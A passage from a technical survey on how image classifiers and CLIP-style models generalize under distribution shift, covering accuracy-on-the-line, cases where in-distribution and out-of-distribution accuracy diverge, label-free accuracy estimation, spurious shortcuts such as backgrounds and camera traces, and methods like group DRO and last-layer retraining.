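The transformed accuracy on any such test set is therefore a linear function of skill. Since skill is the same for both tests, plotting models' transformed accuracies on the second test against those on the first gives a straight line. Its slope is √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1), and a harder second test lowers its intercept.

The model depends on the assumption that a single number, s, describes each classifier's skill. A classifier that relies on grass is better at recognizing cows in pastures than cows on beaches, so a single s can't describe it. Recht and colleagues present the model as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

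Miller and colleagues proved a related result for linear classifiers with two classes. Each class forms a round cloud of points in d dimensions, and the shift rescales the clouds and moves their centers in a random direction. The transformed accuracies then lie close to a line, and the possible deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. When d is large, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given classifier's weights, so the movement barely affects its predictions.

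The proof requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the models. A shift that breaks a shortcut violates this condition because it moves the inputs along the feature the models use. The theory also predicts that the linear relationship will fail when a shift changes the shape of the clouds, and an experiment with small photographs supported this. R² was 0.44 when the researchers added ordinary random noise to the images, but 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of correlations between pixels as the images.

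### Tissue slides from a new hospital

The best-known exception is Camelyon17, a tumor-detection dataset. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. The R² between accuracy at the training hospitals and accuracy at the new one was only 0.40.

Averaging each type of model over ten seeds left R² at 0.39, so luck in individual training runs doesn't explain the scatter. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't help either. Varying the colors of the training images to imitate differences in staining between hospitals raised R² to 0.77, and to 0.95 after averaging over seeds. All of these models had high ID accuracy, so the stronger correlation may not hold for less accurate ones. The result still suggests that the models had been relying on stain color to different degrees, a difference that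 couldn't be seen from their held-out scores.

The test set may also contain less information than you would expect from its size, because its many thousands of images are patches cut from ten slides. Miller and colleagues imitated this by building test sets from altered copies of a few photographs. R² rose from 0.66 to 0.94 as they used more distinct photographs, so some of the scatter on Camelyon17 could come from having so few slides.

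A poor split of the ID data can also weaken the relation. Wildlife cameras take pictures in bursts, and an early version of one dataset randomly divided the pictures in each burst between the training set and the ID test set. Pretrained models then had similarly high ID scores, but their OOD scores varied widely. The relation was much clearer in a later version, which split the pictures by date. ID accuracy is therefore a better guide to OOD accuracy when the ID test set doesn't contain near-copies of the training images.

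### When better scores go with worse performance

On Camelyon17, a model with higher held-out accuracy can be less accurate at a new hospital. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) repeatedly retrained the last layer of each of ten networks with different pretraining seeds, for between one and ten passes over the data. For nearly every network, more passes raised accuracy slightly at the training hospitals but lowered it at the new one.

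The differences in ID accuracy were small, so they also trained sets of classifiers to differ from one another. These covered a wider range of accuracies and made the pattern clear. In some plots, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell, which suggests that further fitting lowers OOD accuracy after some point.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such patterns because of how those studies chose their models. When Teney and colleagues pooled all ten networks and kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes, a vertical band replaced the downward trends. Keeping only the models with the best ID accuracy hides any discarded models that do better on other data.

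Whether test scores rank models correctly after a shift can depend on which models are compared. In Li's example with a reversed shortcut, the intended feature gives 77.5% accuracy everywhere, while the shortcut gives 90% in training and 35% after the reversal. A model that follows the shortcut on a random half of inputs, and the intended feature on the rest, scores 83.8% before the shift and 56.3% after it. Among models that differ only in how much they use the shortcut, higher ID accuracy here always means lower OOD accuracy. But models also differ in general ability, which raises both scores. If a sample runs from AlexNet to the best modern networks, differences in ability can easily hide differences in shortcut use.

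*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) makes a similar point about language models. Models that do better on in-distribution (ID) data usually also do better on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, so scores on any two OOD tests will tend to be correlated. The paper therefore removes the part of each OOD score that ID performance predicts before comparing the tests.

Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns, to differing extents, in four of the five other datasets they examined. In one, which contains birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the stage of training with the highest ID accuracy did not have the highest OOD accuracy. They concede that they can't estimate how common such cases are. Their results show that the trade-off occurs in real data and that a developer can't rule it out by looking at ID scores.

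Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* that mislabeled training data can produce the same reversal. To fit a wrong label, a model has to use irrelevant details of the input, much as Puli and colleagues' linear model used noise to fit the exceptions to its shortcut. Suppose a linear model gives a weight of 0.01 to each of 10,000 independent, irrelevant features, each with a standard deviation of 1. Together they typically change its score by 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. If the intended feature contributes +3 or −3, the model is right 99.9% of the time.

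Suppose a shift moves every irrelevant feature by 0.1 in the direction that raises the score. The score rises by 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.1 = 10, so the model gives the positive answer to almost everything and is right about half the time if the classes are balanced. If each feature moved in a random direction instead, the effects on the score would mostly cancel out. Sanyal and colleagues proved a lower bound on OOD error for linear models under similar conditions and observed the effect in real datasets. Collecting more data may not help, because a larger dataset also contains more wrong labels to fit.

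A weaker exception comes from *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which studies data pooled from several sources when the link between source and label changes. ID worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where a model does worst, did not correlate strongly with OOD worst-group accuracy, and the size of the shift predicted it much better. But the comparison covered only five runs with different random seeds, and models that similar would be hard to rank even where ID and OOD accuracy are linearly related.

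### Benchmarks that cannot penalize a shortcut

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a test can measure reliance on spurious features only if those features change enough between the ID and OOD data to hurt the models that use them. They derive conditions for such a test and show that, under those conditions, ID and OOD accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation. Most popular benchmarks do show this correlation, so on this view they are unsuitable for judging methods that remove shortcuts. The line on these benchmarks is sometimes taken as evidence that shortcuts seldom matter in practice, but it would not support that conclusion if they are right.

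In Li's example, the shortcut rule still beat the intended feature when the shortcut's correlation with the label weakened only slightly. A benchmark with that shift would rank the shortcut model first.

The line is still informative despite this argument. If a benchmark's shift resembles the one a developer expects, the top-ranked model may well be the right choice, even if it relies on a shortcut. But its rank doesn't show that it will perform well under a larger change in the spurious feature.

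### Searching for hidden failures with OODSelect

A strong overall correlation can also hide groups of inputs for which the ranking is reversed. The table illustrates this with invented figures for three models and 100 OOD images.

| Model | ID accuracy | All 100 OOD images | A group of 40 | The other 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 50% | 60% | 43% |
| B | 80% | 60% | 50% | 67% |
| C | 90% | 70% | 40% | 90% |

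Model C is the best overall but the worst for the group of 40. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method for finding such groups without knowing in advance what their members have in common.

They train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same ID data and measure each one's ID accuracy. They then build a grid with a row for each model and a column for each OOD example, entering a 1 where the model is right and a 0 where it is wrong. Finally, they choose a subset size S and look for the S OOD examples on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with ID accuracy across the models.

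Checking every subset would be impossible, so OODSelect gives each example a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimize:

correlation + λ · (S − Σ sⱼ)²

The second term keeps the total weight close to S, and λ sets how strictly. Examples that weaker models get right and stronger models get wrong lower the correlation, so their weights tend to rise. The researchers repeat the search for many values of S. They use 60% of the models to select the examples and 20% to tune the search, and report the correlation on the remaining 20%.

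The researchers trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to tell whether an X-ray shows any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth collection. Across all the images, the correlation between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy was 0.86. On a selected subset of 55,000, about three quarters of the total, it was −0.60. The full list of results gives −0.46 for that subset size, but both figures are negative. With 50,000 images, the correlation was −0.83.

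### Whether such a search always succeeds

The negative correlation persisted on models that played no part in selecting the examples. This is evidence against the objection that anyone who searches through enough subsets will find one with a negative correlation, because a result that merely reflected accidents in particular models' errors should have vanished on other models. Similar architectures might share accidental errors, so Salaudeen and colleagues also selected examples with some families of networks and tested the result on others. For X-rays, the negative correlation became weaker but remained.

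Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, which rules out subset size as the cause of the reversal. This doesn't answer the objection, though, because nobody searched for the random subsets. The examples that models most often got wrong are a more useful comparison. Salaudeen and colleagues report that the correlation on these is near zero, so difficulty alone can't explain the reversal. The correlation was −0.44 on the hardest 7,500 X-rays but 0.80 on the hardest 50,000, compared with −0.83 on the selected subset.

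The results for other datasets are mixed. The table gives the largest subset for each that reached a correlation of −0.3.

| OOD data | Share of examples in the subset | Correlation | Rank correlation | Correlation on equally many of the hardest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| Online comments | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 |
| Camelyon17, one hospital | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
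| Everyday objects (VLCS) | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| Camelyon17, another hospital | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.92 |
| Wildlife cameras | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 | −0.22 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 6% | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

The search found almost nothing among the sketches, so it doesn't always succeed. For the sketches and the first Camelyon17 hospital, the rank correlation is positive. A few models with unusual scores must be producing the negative correlation, while models with higher ID accuracy still generally rank higher. For everyday objects and wildlife cameras, the selected subsets are hard to distinguish from the hardest examples at these sizes, because the standard errors are about 0.15 to 0.18. The evidence for a hidden reversal is therefore strongest for the X-rays and the online comments.

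The share of examples can also exaggerate the harm. In the invented example, the three models got 24, 20 and 16 of the group's 40 images right. If we add 60 images that every model gets right, the accuracies become 84%, 80% and 76%, and the order is still exactly reversed. A search can enlarge a subset with such images with almost no effect on the correlation, so three quarters of the X-rays may belong to the subset while a much smaller number produce the reversal. A correlation also doesn't measure how many points of accuracy separate the models.

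It is also uncertain whether spurious features cause these reversals. Wrong labels could have a similar effect, because a better model is more likely to disagree with a wrong label. But among vision-language models that the researchers had not trained on the X-rays, those with higher ID accuracy also did better on the selected images, with a correlation of 0.94. Wrong labels should have lowered the better models' scores here too, provided that these models could read X-rays reasonably well. The reversal therefore seems to depend on training with the ID data, as it would if a shortcut caused it.

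No one has identified that shortcut. X-rays of patients with one category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs made up 68% of the selected images and 61% of all the images, a modest difference. The share of X-rays without an abnormality was almost the same, at 39% and 38%, so the search did not just pick out one of the two labels. The search needs labeled OOD data and hundreds of trained models, and it used the same images to find the subset and to measure the reversal. A developer can use it to examine a benchmark, but it doesn't give a rule for recognizing new patients for whom the better-scoring model does worse.

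### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Even where accuracy on the line holds, developers need labeled OOD data to fit the line, and they often don't have it. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) shows how to estimate the line without labels, using the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, called their agreement. The paper found that when the accuracies of neural networks lie on a line, the agreement between pairs of them does too, with nearly the same slope and intercept.

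To use this, a developer runs several models on ID inputs and unlabeled OOD inputs, then fits a line to the transformed agreement rates of many pairs of models. For an example with only two pairs, suppose one pair agrees on 80% of ID inputs and 70% of OOD inputs, and the other on 90% and 82%. The line through the two transformed points has a slope of 0.89 and an intercept of −0.22. A model with 85% ID accuracy has a transformed value of 1.036, which the line maps to about 0.70, or an estimated OOD accuracy of 76%.

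If the agreement rates don't fall on a line, the developer has no reason to expect that the accuracies do. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adapts the approach to large pretrained models.

The match between the two lines is an observed pattern that can fail. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) points out that neither kind of line holds under every shift. It describes an experiment that divided images by how much blue they contained, which changed the balance between common and rare features. According to the theory behind the experiment, such a change makes agreement a misleading guide to accuracy.

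The most worrying case is when models share a shortcut. If several models all labeled animals by their background, and the pairing of animals and backgrounds were reversed, the models would still agree on every photograph, but nearly all their answers would be wrong. Detecting the mistake would require labels or a test of whether the models rely on the background.

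## Whether large-scale pretraining reduces the problem

Some of the pretrained models that Miller and colleagues tested lay above the usual line relating ID and OOD accuracy. The best-known case is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images and captions from the web. However, most of the tests on which CLIP does well target the weaknesses of older classifiers, and CLIP looks less robust on tests built around its own weaknesses.

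### Effective robustness

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) begins with two hypothetical models. Under a distribution shift, the first model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and the second's from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate, but it lost 14 percentage points while the first lost 5. To compare them fairly, we need to know how ordinary models with the same starting accuracies would perform under the shift.

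Let acc₁(f) be the accuracy of model f on the standard test and acc₂(f) its accuracy on the shifted one. Let β(x) be the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for an ordinary model with standard accuracy x. Effective robustness is the difference between the actual and the predicted accuracy:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

The line calculated earlier from AlexNet and ResNet-152, with a slope of 0.96 and an intercept of −0.31 on the probit scale, can serve as β. It predicts 69.1% accuracy under shift for a model with 80% accuracy on the original test set, and 82.1% for one with 90%. The first model's effective robustness is therefore 75 − 69.1 = 5.9 points, and the second's is 76 − 82.1 = −6.1 points.

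A method can also raise effective robustness by lowering standard accuracy, so Taori and colleagues measure relative robustness too, which is how much the method changes a given model's shifted accuracy. Adversarial training, which uses images with tiny changes designed to cause errors, shows why both measures are needed. On a test of difficult video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but ResNet-50s trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than ordinary ones.

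Taori and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet models and found that only training on larger and more varied datasets helped with several natural distribution shifts. The gains were small and uneven. In the best case on Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet test set, the drop in accuracy shrank from 8.6 points to 7.5, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images gained nothing. When Taori and colleagues trained models on random fractions of ImageNet, down to 1/32 of the images, accuracy fell but effective robustness stayed the same.

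### CLIP's gain over ImageNet classifiers

CLIP has two networks, one that turns images into embeddings and one that does the same for text. Training uses a contrastive loss, which makes an image's embedding more similar to that of its own caption than to those of other captions. To classify an image, a user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a polar bear", and CLIP picks the class whose text embedding is most similar to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because it requires no labeled examples of the task.

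*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) tested CLIP on seven natural distribution shifts from ImageNet, including sketches, artworks, video frames and objects in unusual settings. An ordinary ResNet-101 made five times as many mistakes on these images as on ImageNet's own test set. Zero-shot CLIP models narrowed the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted images by up to 75%.

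The best CLIP model scored 76.2% on ImageNet, about the same as the ResNet-101. The line predicts that a model with that score will get 64.6% on the new ImageNet test set. CLIP models lose only about 6 points on that set, so this one would score about 70.2%, an effective robustness of between 5 and 6 points.

Radford and colleagues checked whether CLIP did well because its training data contained the test images. They searched for copies of images from 35 test datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2%. By comparing accuracy with and without the copies, they estimated that the overlap had raised the score on any dataset by at most 0.6 points. Their search may have missed some copies, but ObjectNet, one of the seven shifted sets, did not exist when they collected CLIP's training data.

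### Data, captions and the contrastive loss

CLIP differs from an ImageNet classifier in the size and source of its training data, its use of captions in training and text at test time, and its loss function. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, designed experiments to separate these possible causes of CLIP's robustness.

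"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" tested the effect of captions using 463,622 of ImageNet's training images, for which it recovered the titles, descriptions and tags that users of the photo site Flickr had given them. Some networks were trained on the images and this text, using CLIP's method, and others on the same images with ordinary class labels. Both kinds had about the same effective robustness (accuracy on shifted test sets beyond what ordinary test accuracy predicts), well below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the training on captions with the text network from OpenAI's CLIP raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

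They then removed most of the language from YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs on which CLIP training produces effective robustness, and kept the images. They pretrained a network on the photographs alone, teaching it to match altered copies of the same picture, then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 11% of photographs whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on the photographs with all their captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two had similar effective robustness.

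The loss function and the wording of the classes at test time did not explain CLIP's gain in robustness either. Several contrastive methods gave little or no effective robustness when trained on ImageNet's images alone. In more than a hundred experiments with different class wordings, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell, as it would if random guesses were mixed into the predictions. Fang and colleagues also rule out dataset size, based on the experiments with random fractions of ImageNet. They conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the distribution of its training images.

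This conclusion rests on models much weaker than OpenAI's. In the main comparisons, the weaker models classified fewer than half of ImageNet's test images correctly, and applying the result to training on 400 million images is an extrapolation. Captions also supplied the class labels in the YFCC experiment, so it shows that training can do without a language model, but not that it can do without the information in captions. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) argues that captions play a larger role.

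In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on data from six sources, including Flickr, Reddit, Wikipedia and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. No source was best for every distribution shift. For example, Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, while Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet.

Models trained on 7.5 million images from Flickr and 7.5 million from LAION, a collection of captioned images from across the web, were less robust than models trained on the better source alone and more robust than models trained on the worse one. The result was the same with all 30 million images from the two sources. Variety alone therefore doesn't fully explain CLIP's gain. A mixture can still be a sensible choice for a developer who doesn't know which shift to expect, because it avoids the worst result on each shift.

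### What counts as out-of-distribution

CLIP's training data may contain many images that resemble the test images, even if it contains no copies of them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, removed the training images that resembled the test sets more closely than ImageNet's training images do. Models trained on the remaining data lost little accuracy and were still far more robust than ImageNet classifiers of equal accuracy.

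Close matches therefore can't be the whole explanation. But removing only the training images closest to the test sketches leaves other sketches in the training data. A network can still learn from these how people draw animals and objects, so sketches are not a new kind of input for it. A stricter test would remove every sketch from training.

CLIP does well on digitally rendered text, which is common on the web, but it classified only 88% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly. Logistic regression on the raw pixels, one of the simplest methods available, does better. Radford and colleagues searched the training data and found almost no images that resembled MNIST, which makes handwritten digits closer to a new kind of input for CLIP. They conclude that CLIP does little to fix the brittleness of deep learning and instead depends on a training set so varied that nearly every input is in-distribution.

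It is unclear what "out-of-distribution" means for a model trained on much of the web. Nguyen and colleagues avoid the question by defining a shift as a difference between two test sets, such as ImageNet and a set of sketches, regardless of the model's training data. This allows CLIP to be compared with ImageNet classifiers, but those classifiers have an advantage on the ImageNet test set because their training data came from the same source. Zero-shot CLIP doesn't have this advantage, so part of its higher effective robustness may reflect an ImageNet score that understates its general ability.

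A zero-shot model can also use any spurious correlation that its pretraining data shares with the test data, as Radford and colleagues acknowledge.

### What fine-tuning does to the gain

Radford and colleagues also adapted CLIP to ImageNet by keeping its image network fixed and training a logistic regression classifier on its embeddings of ImageNet's training images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted tests fell slightly. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points on artworks, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 2.8 on sketches. Among the shifted sets, it clearly rose only on the new ImageNet test set, whose makers had closely followed the original procedure.

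CLIP lost almost all of its effective robustness, although its accuracy on shifted images fell only a little. If the predicted accuracy on those images rises by about one point for each point gained on ImageNet, CLIP's 9.2-point gain on ImageNet would lower its effective robustness by about 9 points even if its accuracy on shifted images stayed the same. Most of the apparent loss therefore comes from an improvement on ImageNet that did not carry over to other images.

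A classifier trained on 16 images per class matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less robust, and the robustness advantage shrank further as the number of images grew. Fang and colleagues cite work by Andreassen and others in which effective robustness fell almost continuously during fine-tuning.

Radford and colleagues did not settle whether the new classifier had learned spurious features of ImageNet or harmless details, such as how ImageNet's labelers separated two similar classes. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) gives some support to the first explanation. It measured effective robustness on groups of images that differ in the spurious cues common for each class, and CLIP's robustness again dropped significantly after similar training on ImageNet.

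### Backgrounds that mislead CLIP

For *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings, and labeled the backgrounds by hand. They ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, photographs with the highest-accuracy background became the easy group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background became the hard group. The dataset, CounterAnimal, has 13,100 photographs of 45 kinds of animals. The CLIP model recognized 97.6% of the polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass.

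Choosing photographs this way guarantees a gap for the model used to choose them, so the results for other models matter more. The table gives some of these results for image networks in three sizes. The last column is the error rate on the hard photographs divided by the error rate on the easy ones.

| Image network | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
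| Medium (ViT-B/16) | LAION, 2 billion images | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| Large (ViT-L/14) | LAION, 2 billion | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| Largest (ViT-bigG/14) | LAION, 2 billion | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |
| Large | OpenAI, 400 million | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 | 2.0 |
| Large | DataComp, 1 billion, filtered for quality | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 1.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models and filtered data reduce the problem, while more data alone does little. Increasing the training set from 400 million to 2 billion LAION images reduced the large network's drop only from 17.6 points to 16.0.

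The error rate of every model in the table nearly doubled on the hard photographs, which suggests more caution about whether larger models and filtered data help. Better models lose fewer points partly because they make fewer errors on both groups, so a smaller drop doesn't by itself show that they use the background less.

ImageNet classifiers were more robust than CLIP models on this test, the reverse of the earlier results. The reversal shows that CLIP's advantage depends on which model's weaknesses a test targets. It doesn't mean that ImageNet classifiers are less prone to shortcuts in general, because Wang and colleagues chose the photographs to mislead CLIP.

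The hard photographs may also be hard for reasons other than their backgrounds. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) replaced the backgrounds with gray and cropped each picture to the animal. For a large CLIP model, the gap between the two groups shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5, so more than half of it remained after the backgrounds were removed. CounterAnimal therefore overstates how much CLIP depends on backgrounds.

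Pasting the same birds onto different backgrounds avoids this problem. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognized 88.3% of waterbirds shown on water but only 70.1% of those shown on land. This is good evidence that CLIP uses the background, even after training on hundreds of millions of images.

### Model size, data size and filtering in 194 models

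In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public models that, like CLIP, match images with text. The models had 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and were trained on 13 million to 12.8 billion images. The researchers measured accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on two datasets with spurious features.

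The first is CelebA, the celebrity photographs in which gender is a spurious feature for judging hair color. In the second, UrbanCars, the model classifies cars as city cars or country cars. Each picture shows a car pasted onto a city or country background, next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow. The combinations of car, background and object give eight groups, and in some of them both the background and the object suggest the wrong answer. The table shows rank correlations across the 194 models.

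| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training images | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models usually scored higher on ImageNet, but size had almost no relation to worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. ImageNet accuracy was also a poor predictor. Three models that scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars.

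The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 on pictures where the background and the object both matched the car, and 0.16 where both conflicted with it. Larger models may be better at using context, which helps only when the context points to the right answer. This could explain why size stopped helping.

Models of different sizes also differ in other ways, so Sarridis and colleagues compared models within 11 sets that varied only in size. A larger model was on average 2.6 points better on ImageNet and 4.2 points worse on UrbanCars. This is weak evidence that size does harm, because the average covers 26 overlapping pairs and the results vary widely. In one set, worst-group accuracy went from 72.8% to 48.8%, then 70.0%, then 78.4% as the models grew.

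The largest model did worse than the smallest in all five groups of SigLIP models, a family developed by Google. In the other six groups, the largest did better in four, the same in one and much worse in one. The effect of size therefore seems to depend on the kind of model.

The correlation between data size and worst-group accuracy comes partly from the models with the smallest training sets, which could recognize very little. Those trained on 13 million images averaged 3.8% accuracy on ImageNet, so their low worst-group accuracy reflects poor recognition in general.

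Sarridis and colleagues report that filtering training data produces gains of up to 25 points. Models trained on one filtered dataset of about 2 billion images averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for an unfiltered dataset of similar size. These averages cover different model designs, so filtering may not account for the whole gap. When two sets of a billion images were drawn from the same pool, one filtered and one unfiltered, models trained on either set averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars. On CelebA, models trained on the filtered set scored 81.1%, compared with 52.7% for the unfiltered set.

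The two studies had different results for model size and data. On CounterAnimal, larger models lost less accuracy and more training data made little difference. On UrbanCars, the amount of data was a better predictor than model size. Several differences between the tests could explain this. CounterAnimal uses real photographs and a thousand possible answers, while UrbanCars uses composite pictures and two possible answers.

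UrbanCars scores also seem sensitive to how researchers run the test. Rubinstein and colleagues report a score of 87.2% for a large OpenAI CLIP model, while the OpenAI models tested by Sarridis and colleagues averaged 48.7%. That average includes smaller models, but differences in how the classes were worded may also contribute to the gap. When Sarridis and colleagues used a standard set of 80 wordings, the correlation between score and model size rose from 0.05 to 0.19.

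### Traces of the camera

Pretrained networks can also use features that people don't notice. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the faint traces that a camera and image-processing software leave in a photograph's pixels. These traces can predict what a photograph shows because people photograph different things with different equipment. In LAION, for example, pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

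To test whether such a correlation creates a shortcut, the researchers assigned one of 22 JPEG compression settings to each ImageNet class. They then trained ResNet-50s on versions of ImageNet in which a growing share of the images were compressed with their class's setting. As the correlation became strong, accuracy fell on the ordinary test images but rose on test images compressed in the same way as the training images. Models that used the compression to identify classes would therefore have scored higher on a held-out test from the same source.

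These networks also became better at detecting traces that the researchers had not linked to the classes, such as those left by resizing or by different makes of camera. Training on images in which one trace correlated with the class had apparently made the networks more sensitive to fine pixel detail in general.

The second experiment used CLIP's training method on three sets of 6.4 million LAION images. One set kept the natural correlation between subject and camera settings, and the researchers selected images to make it stronger in another set and weaker in the third. They gave each network a photograph and had it find a picture of the same thing taken with another type of camera. The result depended more on whether the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the original photograph when the correlation in training was stronger. Selecting images also changed the mix of subjects,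 so this experiment isolates the effect of the correlation less well than the one with compression settings.

Neither experiment shows how much harm these traces do in ordinary use. The natural correlation between compression and class in ImageNet is weak, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training a ResNet-50 on blurred, recolored and gray versions of images made it less sensitive to the traces and raised its accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. But a network trained on gray images also learns to recognize things without color, which should help with sketches even if its sensitivity to the traces doesn't change.

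### Where pretraining helps

In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 models not trained on captions. They used ImageNet photographs labeled with what is unusual about each one. At the same overall accuracy, the CLIP models did better than the others when an object had an unusual size, color, shape or texture, or was an unusual member of its class. They did worse when the object was in an unusual pose or only partly visible. They followed the same trend as the other models when the background was unusual.

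The source of the training data also mattered. CLIP models trained on LAION did better with unusual shapes, while those trained on OpenAI's data did better with unusual poses and backgrounds. Fine-tuning on ImageNet made CLIP better with partly visible objects but worse with unusual textures.

Pretraining therefore helps most when the web has many examples of the changed inputs, as it does for drawings and objects in unusual colors. It helps less when a spurious feature predicts the label both on the web and in ImageNet, which is often true of backgrounds. On inputs that are rare in its training data, such as MNIST's digits, CLIP can do worse than a very simple classifier. Pretraining also doesn't remove underspecification, because the pretrained BiT models' results on the stress tests still varied with the random seed.

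Training on captions also creates problems that ordinary classifiers don't have. *From What to How* (2025) identified more than 220 failures in CLIP models. Some came from ambiguous class names, such as "crane" (a bird or a machine), and others from words in the image. CLIP was much worse than linear classifiers at handling both, though it was more robust to spurious correlations. Larger CLIP models did better.

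It is less clear how much pretraining helps language models. In 2021, Radford and colleagues wondered whether GPT models would show the same gains as CLIP, and cited mixed results. Pretraining had improved accuracy after a distribution shift in sentiment analysis, but studies of question answering had found little effective robustness. Those results predate today's general-purpose models.

The CLIP comparison is hard to repeat with large language models, because measuring effective robustness requires a baseline of models trained on one known source, and developers often keep their training text secret. RoBERTa did not rely on some of the clues that BERT used, which suggests that more pretraining can remove particular shortcuts. But comparing these two models doesn't show how accuracy after a distribution shift changes as language models and their training data grow.

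## Methods for finding and removing shortcuts

When pretraining doesn't remove a shortcut, developers can change how they train on their own data. The methods for doing this differ mainly in the information they need. Some need labels for the spurious feature, and others need data from several sources. Methods that need neither rely on assumptions about what shortcuts look like.

### Training for the worst group

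A common test case is Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Bird type and background define four groups, and the smaller groups are those where the background is unusual for the bird. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. Its accuracy was 84.1% on average but 69.1% on the worst group.

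Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) introduced Waterbirds in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, along with a training method called group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples. If R_G(h) is the average loss of model h on group G, group DRO instead looks for the model that achieves:

min over h of [ max over G of R_G(h) ]

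In the cow and camel example, the background model and the animal model have the same average error, but the highest error on any single group is 100% for the background model and 5% for the animal model.

Group DRO gives each group a weight and raises it when the group's loss is high. This has little effect on a large network that can memorize the rare examples, because every group's training loss then approaches zero. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues therefore combined group DRO with a strong penalty on large network weights and stopped training early.

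### Retraining only the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) proposed a remedy that takes less computation. It keeps a trained network fixed except for the last layer, which combines the network's features into an answer, and retrains that layer on a small dataset with the same number of examples from each group. If this works, the network had already learned the intended feature, but the old last layer gave it too little weight.

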